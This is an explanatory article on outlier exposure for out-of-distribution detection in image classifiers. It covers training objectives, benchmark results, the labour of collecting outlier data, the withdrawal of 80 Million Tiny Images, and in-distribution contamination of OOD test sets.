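# Synthetic Outliers for Out-of-Distribution Detection: The Labour and Contamination Problems of Collected Outlier Data

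## What is outlier training data, and why does a classifier need it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier has learned. A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will eventually receive a picture of something else, such as an apple, and should flag it rather than assign it to one of the ten classes. Outlier training data are examples of such inputs, which developers add to training so that the network learns to give unfamiliar inputs low confidence. Developers can collect outliers from the web or existing datasets, or generate them with an algorithm. Those who favour generating outliers object that collecting them takes a great deal of work and lets in examples of the classifier's own classes.

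### Why a network can be confident about a moose

In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on road scenes from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset and ran it on a picture containing a moose. The detector had no class for moose, only for things like cars and stop signs, yet it gave the animal a high-confidence prediction.

This happens because a classifier's probabilities and its training both cover only the known classes. The last layer of the network outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities add up to one across the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Training minimises the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It uses only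 examples that belong to a known class, so the loss does not directly constrain the output for other inputs.

Du and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy classifier for three clusters of points in a plane. Its confidence stays high in regions far from all three clusters. A two-class version shows why. If a straight line separates the classes, the gap between the two logits grows in proportion to the distance from the line. Where the gap is 2, the softmax gives the favoured class a probability of 0.88. That probability rises to 0.98 at twice the distance and 0.9997 at four times the distance, even if no training example lay that far from the line.

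The same thing happens with images. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution of the classes a classifier is trained to recognise, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs belong to none of those classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the same classes look different. Most work on OOD detection concerns semantic shift, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a dog classifier. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where caution may require rejecting any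 input that differs from the training data.

Some OOD inputs are much harder to spot than others. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detection methods, near-OOD test sets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ visibly in style or domain. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) keep this distinction for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The near-OOD sets are photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. They found no clear semantic division for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are very mixed, so they grouped its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. If detectors do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD sets, that is therefore partly because the sets were classed as near-OOD for being hard.

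### Scores and metrics

A detector needs a number to threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest one, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class. A low value is treated as a sign that the input is OOD. This works better than one might expect from the 91% for noise, because real digits usually get a higher value still. Detection depends on the ordering of the values, and the absolute confidence can be badly misleading.

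Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the logits directly. With f_i(x) as the logit for class i, their energy score (at its default temperature of 1) is

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)),

and a higher energy points to an OOD input. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the energy by that constant, so the energy keeps information about the overall size of the logits that the softmax discards. In one pair of images, a CIFAR-10 photograph had a maximum softmax probability of 1.0 and a house number had 0.99, which is hardly a difference. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

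Two metrics summarise how well a score separates ID and OOD inputs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. In the usual convention, which Liu and colleagues follow, this is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

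*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which introduced training on outliers, treats OOD as the positive class. Its FPR95 is therefore the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. Most later papers treat ID as positive, though Zhang and colleagues keep OOD as the positive class.

The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values. Suppose that 90 of 100 OOD inputs score above every ID input, and that the other ten have scores distributed exactly like those of ID inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts about 95% of those ten, so FPR95 is about 9.5%. Under the reversed convention, the threshold must flag 95 OOD inputs, including five of those ten, which means flagging about half of all ID inputs, so FPR95 is about 50%. The AUROC is 95% under both conventions. FPR95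 values from papers that use different conventions are therefore not comparable.

Under the usual convention, Liu and colleagues report that replacing MSP with energy lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. But Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *AOE* that energy did worse than MSP on near-OOD inputs for a different CIFAR-10 network, at 61.3% compared with 48.2%.

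### The Outlier Exposure objective

A better score can only exploit differences that the network already produces. Outlier Exposure (OE), the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, changes the network. For a classifier that gives class c the probability p_c(x), training minimises

average over ID examples of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of [H(U; p(x))].

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, with y as the correct class. The second term applies to the outliers, which need no class labels. H(U; p(x)) is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the k classes a probability of 1/k, to the network's prediction. It equals −(1/k) Σ_c log p_c(x), which is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count relative to the normal task. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and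 chose these values so that classification accuracy barely fell.

Take ten classes and an outlier, say a school bus, that the network calls a truck with probability 0.91 while giving each of the other nine classes 0.01. The outlier term is

−(1/10) × (log 0.91 + 9 × log 0.01) ≈ 4.15.

A uniform prediction of 0.10 for every class gives a loss of log 10, or about 2.30, which is the term's minimum. Most of the excess over this minimum comes from the nine tiny probabilities, because the negative logarithm rises steeply near zero. The gradient of the term with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 0.10, so one training step lowers the truck logit in proportion to 0.81 and raises each of the others in proportion to 0.09. Repeating such steps over many varied outliers is supposed to make the network less confident on inputs outside its known classes, including kinds of outlier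 absent from training, but experiments have to test whether the effect extends to those new kinds.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Hendrycks and colleagues first trained image classifiers normally, then fine-tuned most of them with the OE objective for ten more passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset SVHN, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed images that also appear in CIFAR. As outliers, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, for classifiers of larger images, and sentences from Wikipedia for text classifiers. They tested the classifiers on outliers from other sources, which they did not use to tune any settings.

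Average FPR95, with OOD as the positive class, fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Classification error rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27% in one CIFAR-10 comparison. Training with outliers from the start lowered the error to 4.26% and FPR95 to 6.15%, but took more time.

The averages somewhat overstate OE's benefit, because three of the eight test sets for each CIFAR classifier were artificial (two of random noise and one of computer-drawn blobs), and OE made large gains on them. On the five sets of real images, the average FPR95 for CIFAR-100 fell from 70.0% to 53.3%. In the hardest case, where the unknown inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. A classifier of 365 kinds of scene did no better after OE at detecting 69 further kinds as unknown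 (87.3% before, 87.5% after). The low confidence learned through OE carried over to new kinds of outlier, but much less to those that closely resembled the known classes.

### The method in 2026, and a dispute about its target

Wan and colleagues compare OE with newer methods on the OpenOOD v1.5 tests. They define FPR95 with ID as positive, so their values are not directly comparable with the 2018 series. The CIFAR classifiers used outliers from Tiny ImageNet-597, whose classes overlap with neither the known classes nor the test sets. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the outliers came from the remaining 800 classes. By contrast, LogitNorm trains on no outliers and holds the length of the logit vector constant during training.

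| Known classes | Test inputs | MSP, no outliers | LogitNorm, no outliers | OE | AOE, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near-OOD | 48.2 | 29.3 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | far-OOD | 31.7 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | near-OOD | 54.8 | 62.9 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | far-OOD | 58.7 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | near-OOD | 54.8 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | far-OOD | 35.4 | 25.3 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

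*FPR95 in percent, lower is better; values from Wan and colleagues.*

On the CIFAR classifiers, OE cuts near-OOD errors by more than 20 points, and no method without outliers in the comparison comes close on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, OE gains about two points on near-OOD inputs and almost nothing on far-OOD ones, where LogitNorm is ten points better. A classifier therefore does not strictly need outlier data, which helped a great deal with small images and similar-looking unknowns but far less at the larger scale. One likely reason for the pattern on CIFAR-100 is that the training outliers were object photographs, much like those in the near-OOD tests and quite unlike digits or textures.

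Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target and propose their own method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE). A school bus resembles a truck more than it resembles a cat. Training the network to treat all classes as equally likely erases that relation, an effect they call over-softening. They argue mathematically that this leads to a suboptimal bound on the separation between ID and OOD scores. AOE instead uses the network's own prediction as the target, after flattening it by dividing the logits by a learned temperature. In the example above, a temperature of 4.5 turns 0.91 for truck into a target of about 0.23, with about 0.085 for each other class, whereas OE's target is 0.10 for every class.

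AOE beats OE in every row of the table, mostly by one to three points. The exception is a gain of 8.7 points on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, which deserves some caution because results there vary by two to three points between runs. Wan and colleagues' two control runs, Random-Hard and Random-Soft, also improved on OE in that row, at 51.2% and 50.2%, so part of the benefit may come from dropping the uniform target rather than preserving resemblances.

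Researchers had already proposed alternatives to the uniform target. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks to give ID examples low energy and outliers high energy, again with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for OE. These methods differ in what they train the network to output for an outlier, but they all require a set of outliers.

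### What an outlier set has to satisfy

The outlier set has to be varied because developers cannot know which unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive. A narrow set can fail. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers were CIFAR-10 images.

The outlier set must also contain no ID examples. The objective treats everything in the set as an outlier, so if a cat photograph slips in, the outlier term pushes its prediction towards uniform. If the classifier has a cat class, this conflicts with the classification term, which pushes the probability of "cat" towards 1. If the same photograph carried equal weight in the ID data and in the outlier set, with λ at 0.5 and ten classes, the total loss would be lowest when "cat" had a probability of 0.70 instead of 1.

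These demands conflict in practice because a broader source is more likely to include the known classes. Du and colleagues, in the VOS paper, call real outlier datasets costly and sometimes infeasible to obtain. They argue that assembling a sufficiently diverse set can be prohibitive, and that someone must then carefully remove any overlap with the ID data. VOS instead generates outliers in the network's own feature space, and they present it as usable with any ID data "without manual data collection or cleaning".

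*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument for Dream-OOD, which generates outliers as images. It describes preparing outlier data as "labor-intensive and inflexible" and calls automatic generation a long-desired alternative. Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried generated images in 2018 and found that real ones worked better, so the appeal of automation was that it would avoid the labour and the contamination. Neither the VOS nor the Dream-OOD introduction gives a figure for the hours of work or the share of ID examples that cleaning would have to remove.

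## What does it take to collect real outliers?

*Taylor Outlier Exposure* (Fukuda and Aizawa, 2024) reviews earlier work and distinguishes three burdens of collecting outliers: gathering varied data, sorting it into ID and OOD examples, and spending the computing time to train on a large set.

Computation is the easiest demand to limit, because a network doesn't have to train on the whole outlier set. Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images because they fine-tuned their classifiers briefly. The labour of gathering outliers depends on how many a classifier needs, how varied they must be, and whether someone has already assembled a suitable set.

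### Variety against volume

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of variety with the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. A looser threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so the AUPR summarizes both as roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on how common OOD inputs are. These tests had one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so random guessing would score about 17%.

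A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUPR of 78.5% with outliers from 10 classes of CIFAR-100, 85.1% with 30 classes, and 85.3% with 50. Adding classes beyond 50 barely helped. In the main experiment, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because CIFAR-100 was normally one of the test sets and the averages may therefore cover different tests.

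These results do not separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so moving from 10 to 30 classes would also triple the number of images unless the researchers held it fixed, and they do not mention doing so. Two of their other findings give a better comparison because the outlier sets are the same size. Using only 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images made detection negligibly worse, whereas the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which cover only ten classes, hardly helped the CIFAR-100 classifier.

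The exact source mattered less for text. A classifier of film reviews had an average AUROC of 89.3% with outliers from Wikipedia and 90.1% with outliers from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that they had to make the outlier text look more like the ID text. Otherwise the network could distinguish the two by superficial cues, which made it a weaker detector. Even a free source may therefore need some preparation.

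Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, give a theoretical argument for using varied outliers. Many rules can separate the ID data from one outlier set and still disagree about other inputs. Suppose a classifier recognises animals and all its training outliers are vehicles. A detector could succeed in training by rejecting anything with wheels, or anything that is not a known animal. Adding furniture to the outliers rules out the first rule.

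Their first theorem bounds a detector's expected error on test inputs by a sum of terms. Most of these concern how well the network fits its training data, how flexible it is and how many examples it has. The term that depends on variety is the distribution shift error,

sup_{h ∈ H\*_aux} ε(h, h\*_ood).

Here H\*_aux is the set of detectors that are ideal on the ID data and the training outliers, while h\*_ood is a detector that is ideal on the real mixture of test inputs. The function ε gives the expected disagreement between two detectors on that mixture, and "sup" takes the worst case. When the outlier set gains new classes and keeps the old ones, any detector that is ideal for the larger set is also ideal for the smaller one, but some detectors that are ideal for the smaller set fail on the larger one. The worst case over the remaining detectors cannot be worse than before, so the upper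 bound on the error is no higher with the more varied set, which is the conclusion of the second theorem.

This guarantee is fairly weak. The theorem concerns an upper bound on the error, not the error itself, and the bound may stay the same. It also compares only sets where one contains the other, and it assumes that every training outlier really is OOD.

The experiment is more informative, because Yao and colleagues varied size and variety separately. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with outliers from a version of ImageNet with shrunken images, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Detection stayed roughly stable when they kept all the classes but cut the number of images in steps to 10%. When they held the size at 10% and cut the number of classes in steps to 100, every method they tested became significantly worse. Ten percent of this set is still about 128,000 images, so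 the result supports choosing variety over volume only for fairly large sets.

### What happened to the standard source

80 Million Tiny Images collected its images automatically. Starting in 2006, it took more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and downloaded pictures for each noun from search engines, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. This produced 79.3 million images of 32 by 32 pixels.

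The nouns included slurs, and nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the same racial slur. The collection also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without consent, as described in VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Research by Abeba Birhane led to the dataset's withdrawal, according to *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), an announcement from Ireland's science funder, SFI.

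At the end of June 2020 the dataset's creators, Antonio Torralba and Bill Freeman of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University, took it offline permanently and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In a statement that The Next Web (2020) reprinted, they blamed the automated collection procedure and said the images were so many and so small that even manual inspection would offer no guarantee.

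Part of the dataset was still in use in 2024, when Fukuda and Aizawa trained on 300K Random Images, a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images that they credit to Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) acknowledged the offensive labels but wrote that they had to use the dataset to compare their results with earlier work. Abandoning 80 Million Tiny Images completely would also be difficult because CIFAR-10 is a relabelled part of it.

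The subset is less than half a percent of the original, but it is six times the size of the 50,000-image sample that had worked nearly as well. Other researchers have used ImageNet and its smaller versions. Gathering outliers for a classifier of everyday photographs therefore mostly means downloading an existing dataset.

### Subjects with no ready source

This is much less useful for fine-grained classifiers, whose classes closely resemble one another. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tested such classifiers on aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, with 90 to 200 known classes for each. They held out other classes from the same datasets as unfamiliar inputs. Their outliers came from WebVision, a large set of images found by searching Flickr and Google for the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

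At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, OE raised the bird classifier's detection rate for butterflies, cars and aircraft by 29.3 percentage points but lowered it for unfamiliar bird species by 1.0 point. Classifiers trained on aircraft, cars and butterflies also became worse at detecting unfamiliar types within their own category, by 1.3, 3.6 and 1.8 points respectively. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the images in the network's feature space, the WebVision outliers surrounded the unrelated objects. The unfamiliar birds spread over a much wider area, and many lay close to the known species or among them.

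The design of the experiment partly explains this failure. Zhang and colleagues removed all 491,000 WebVision images related to the four subjects, so that the outliers would contain no information about the test classes. A developer who wanted a better bird detector could collect photographs of other birds. But someone who can tell the species apart would then have to check that none of the photographs shows a known species, which could take a lot of work even if the photographs were easy to collect.

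Medical and industrial images raise a different problem, because ordinary web photographs look nothing like them. Liznerski and colleagues used ImageNet-22K as the outlier set for MVTec-AD, where the task is to find defects, such as damaged screws, in photographs of manufactured objects. Their two main methods reached AUROCs of about 66% and 70%, while a specialised method from other researchers reached about 99%. Adding more ImageNet images made little difference. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that industrial images would make more useful outliers but are less widely available. They expect random photographs to be similarly uninformative for medical images, though they did not test this.

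Object detectors classify regions of a picture, so their outliers must also be regions. A whole street photograph with a moose in it cannot serve as an outlier, because it also shows cars, which belong to a known class. Someone would have to find the moose and draw a box around it.

### Stretching a small set

Several methods try to get more variety from the outliers that a developer already has. Zhang and colleagues proposed Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), which combines ID images with outliers. In one version it blends the pixels,

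x̃ = λ x_in + (1 − λ) x_out,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the other version it pastes a patch of one image into the other. The training target changes in the same proportion, from full confidence in the correct class at λ = 1 to a uniform prediction at λ = 0. For a classifier of 200 bird species, a blend with λ = 0.6 has a target of 0.602 for the species in the ID image and 0.002 for each of the others. The mixed images fill some of the space between the known classes and the collected outliers, and the network learns to become gradually less confident across it.

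The patch version increased the detection rate for unfamiliar fine-grained inputs by 8.0 percentage points for aircraft, 12.8 for cars, 7.4 for butterflies and 4.3 for birds, relative to a classifier trained without outliers. Plain OE had lowered the rate in all four cases. Even with the patch version, the bird classifier detected only about 27% of unfamiliar species, so mixing was a poor replacement for outliers that resemble the test inputs.

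Zhu, Yu and colleagues, in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, start from the collected outliers alone. Their method, DivOE, slightly changes an outlier's pixels in whichever direction increases the outlier loss. The network is too confident on the changed image, and training then lowers that confidence. A fixed limit on the size of the changes keeps the new image close to the original. DivOE alters only some of the outliers in each batch, because altering all of them could make detection worse.

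Zhu and colleagues report that DivOE lowered the average FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. These gains are modest and do not appear in every comparison. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned existing classifiers with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, while Yao and colleagues ran full training with the shrunken ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, full training | CIFAR-100, full training |
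|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 13.8 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| MixOE | 13.6 | 35.3 | 14.5 | 27.7 |
| DivOE | 11.7 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 18.9 |

*FPR95 in percent, lower is better; fine-tuning results from Zhu and colleagues, full-training results from Yao and colleagues.*

MixOE did clearly worse than plain OE in three of the four columns, so its benefit for fine-grained classes does not extend to these broader ones. DivOE did better than OE in three columns but worse on CIFAR-10 with full training.

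Yao and colleagues propose a third method, diverseMix, which blends pairs of outliers and gives more weight to the one the network is less able to recognise as OOD. With ImageNet-200 as the ID data, it lowered the FPR95 on far-OOD inputs from 55.0% for OE to 48.6%. On near-OOD inputs it did not improve on OE, with an FPR95 of 59.8% compared with 59.1%. A blend of two unrelated photographs may be new, but there is little reason to expect it to resemble a known class.

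These methods also take computing time. In Yao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, training took 1.99 hours with outliers and an energy loss, 2.20 hours with DiverseMix, and 4.88 hours with DivOE.

### How far a few outliers can go

Liznerski and colleagues question whether a large outlier set is necessary. They worked on anomaly detection, where a detector learns what normal data look like and flags everything else. In their main tests, one class, such as aeroplanes, counted as normal, and the dataset's other classes were the anomalies. They trained the detector on images of the normal class and on outliers from another source that contained none of the anomaly classes.

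With each of 30 ImageNet classes used in turn as the normal class, the best earlier method had an average AUROC of 91.6%. A standard classifier trained to separate the normal class from outliers reached 97.7% with the full outlier set. It needed only about 256 random outliers to beat the earlier method.

Training with a single outlier can help a detector or badly harm it. The best outlier gave an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten of the ImageNet classes, with a method that pulls normal images towards one point in feature space and pushes outliers away from it. This is an upper estimate, because finding that outlier meant choosing the image that produced the highest score on the test data, which a developer could not do in practice. The worst single outlier for the standard classifier gave an AUROC of 26.3%, far below chance.

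With no outliers and no further training, they used CLIP, a network that other researchers had trained to match images with their captions. They compared each image with two phrases, one naming the normal class (such as "a photo of a ship") and the other reading "a photo of something". This gave an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the 30 ImageNet classes. But CLIP had learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, so this approach relies on data collected earlier for another purpose. It also did badly on handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 59.0%. Training CLIP further on outliers and normal images raised that to 96.0%.

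The low outlier counts probably do not carry over directly to classifiers with many classes. A detector for one class only has to learn the boundary of a single, fairly uniform group. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test, so that all classes but one were normal, the detectors needed more outliers to do well. This is closer to ordinary classification, but their detectors ignored the differences between the normal classes. An OOD detector can use the class labels, which might reduce the number of outliers it needs.

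Variety also seems to matter less with one normal class. Liznerski and colleagues found that a detector of unfamiliar objects worked well with automobiles as the normal class even when all its training outliers were beavers, although more outlier classes still improved average performance. By contrast, ten classes of outliers had hardly helped the CIFAR-100 classifier. The experiments on many-class classifiers support using tens of thousands of varied images, but they did not test whether a few hundred would be enough.

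### The missing measurements

These papers claim that collecting outliers takes a great deal of work, but none measures how much. Fukuda and Aizawa call large, high-quality sets challenging to build and annotation often time-consuming, but they give no hours or prices. Yao and colleagues describe collecting sufficiently varied outliers as "difficult and costly", also without a figure, and the hours they report are for training. Zhu and colleagues argue more specifically that developers can hardly know which examples lie near the boundary between ID and OOD inputs. That is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it does not establish how much work is involved.

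All three groups used existing datasets for their own image experiments instead of gathering new ones. Without measurements, it is therefore hard to accept the claim that collecting outliers takes a lot of work for everyday photographs. The claim is more plausible for bird species, medical scans and objects within street scenes, where an expert may need to identify a useful outlier or a person may need to mark it by hand. A proper estimate would include the number of candidate images inspected per usable outlier and the time each inspection took.

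## How do in-distribution examples get into an outlier set, and what does it take to remove them?

People usually build large image collections for other purposes, so it is rarely possible to tell from the labels whether an image shows one of a particular classifier's known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, distinguish two kinds of contamination. Contamination is categorical when a whole class in the collection matches a known class or falls within one, and incidental when an image labelled as something else also contains a known object. They count an image as OOD only if it shows no object from any known class, even in the background.

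### Routes of contamination

Sometimes the same image is in both the in-distribution dataset and the outlier set. CIFAR-10's images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a developer who used that whole collection as outliers would train a CIFAR-10 classifier to treat the same photograph as, for example, both a cat and an outlier.

The same class can also appear under another name. Places, a collection of scene photographs, has "hayfield", while ImageNet-1K, the standard thousand-class version of ImageNet, has "hay". Similarly, an "analytical balance" is a "scale", and pictures of an "organ pipe" show an "organ".

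Because of label hierarchies, a class can be outside the in-distribution label set and still contain in-distribution examples. ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, which has 21,843 classes, and both take their classes from WordNet, where general nouns branch into more specific ones. "Bobwhite quail", "king vulture" and "rainbow lorikeet" are outside ImageNet-1K, but "quail", "vulture" and "lorikeet" are in it. A general class outside ImageNet-1K can also contain pictures of a more specific class that is in it. Even a careful search of the hierarchy would miss some cases. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in WordNet, yet its pictures mostly show German shepherds.

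Incidental contamination, in which an in-distribution object happens to appear in an outlier image, can occur whatever the outlier class is called. Bitterwolf and colleagues found plates in pictures of table knives and zebras among the examples of a "striped" texture. One photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, had oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet-1K class.

People can also disagree about where a class ends. The ImageNet-1K class for orangutans lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits only the first name. CIFAR-10's "truck" class excludes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. Similarly, when Hendrycks and colleagues tested a house-number classifier on photographs of letters, they removed "O" and "l" because these can look like digits.

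### What the audits found

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the most common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K. They left unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample, out of the calculation.

| Test set | How its makers chose the images | Share found to be ID |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 scene categories thought to be absent from ImageNet-1K | 59.5% |
| Species | species thought to be absent from ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
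| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes, chosen by distance in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes, chosen by distance in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K images, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | random ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | classes in the 2010 ImageNet challenge but not the 2012 one | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
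| Textures, reduced | the same without four patterns that match known classes | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images outside ImageNet-1K that fooled a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | images that human labellers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 selected plant species | 2.5% |

*Shares from Bitterwolf and colleagues.*

With 400 images, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the exact order of the rows is uncertain. It is much clearer that selecting images by class usually left at least a fifth of them in-distribution. The two exceptions are a set that people checked image by image and a set limited to a narrow subject.

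Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined test sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They first marked whole classes as ID, such as the six dog breeds in Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images. They then searched the remaining classes for individual ID images.

For CIFAR-10, the paper reports 1,207 ID images among the 10,000 in the Tiny ImageNet test set, or 12.1%, although its introduction gives a figure of around 15%. For CIFAR-100, the count was 2,502. The difference was far greater for LSUN, a set of 10,000 scene photographs, which contained two ID images for CIFAR-10 and 2,429 for CIFAR-100, probably because CIFAR-100 has classes for furniture, which often appears in pictures of rooms. An outlier set that is clean for one classifier may therefore be unusable for another.

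### How contamination changes test scores

Contamination makes a good detector look bad, because the test counts an accepted image as an error even when it really shows a known class. If c is the contamination rate, a is the share of the hidden ID images that the detector accepts, and F is its FPR95 on the images that really are OOD, the measured value is

measured FPR95 = c × a + (1 − c) × F.

Suppose a detector rejects every OOD image in Species and accepts 95% of the ID images, as it does for ordinary ID data. Its measured FPR95 would still be about 54% (0.57 × 0.95), because 57% of the images in Species are ID.

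Removing the ID images lowers the measured value by c × (a − F), so a detector with a lower F gains more. Bitterwolf and colleagues observed this when they used a vision transformer classifier to compare MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the known classes in feature space, allowing for how spread out the classes are. Contamination had made the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP look smaller than it was. Cleaning the Species sample lowered FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance, and cleaning Places lowered it by 19.6 and 26.3 points.

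It can also penalise a better classifier. The vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges behind the flying fox, which the test counted as a mistake. An older network, ResNet-50, wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but with low enough confidence that the test counted the image as correctly rejected.

Yang and colleagues corrected the test by moving ID images from the OOD side to the ID side instead of deleting them, which made detection results much worse. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and Tiny ImageNet as the source of OOD images, FPR95 rose from 1.56% to 50.6% for the energy score, and from 0.46% to 55.0% for ODIN, a method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input.

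One would expect a rise of that size from detectors that recognise which dataset an image comes from and ignore what it shows. After the change, the ID set has 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet. A threshold that accepts 95% of these 11,207 images must accept at least 647 of the Tiny ImageNet images, or 54%. A detector that cannot distinguish Tiny ImageNet's ID images from its OOD images would then accept about 54% of the OOD images too.

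ODIN's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 88.8%, slightly more than relabelling 1,207 images could cause by itself, so the two tests probably differed in some other way too. Still, the near-perfect original scores were poor evidence that the detectors could recognise unfamiliar classes.

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of ID and OOD test data affected their results more than the choice of detection method. They consider some benchmarks too trivial to be useful and argue that others contain OOD examples that are practically undetectable.

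### Cleaning without looking at every image

Removing duplicates is the easiest form of cleaning. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K, their name for the full ImageNet collection. Removing the CIFAR images would have left many other pictures of cats, dogs and trucks in the outlier set. Removing ImageNet-1K took out all 200 classes that their Tiny ImageNet classifier was trained on, but not the related classes elsewhere in the hierarchy.

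Filtering by class name removes more if someone also checks for synonyms and for broader and narrower classes, but it cannot find incidental objects. In the Textures set, for example, other researchers had removed four patterns that match ImageNet-1K classes (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled). The ID share fell only from 25.6% to 20.0%, which implies that roughly 70% of the ID images remained.

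A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing a suitable source. Wan and colleagues split ImageNet-1K into 200 known classes and 800 outlier classes. No class in ImageNet-1K is an ancestor of another, so this split rules out contamination through the hierarchy. A picture from an outlier class can still have an object from a known class in the background.

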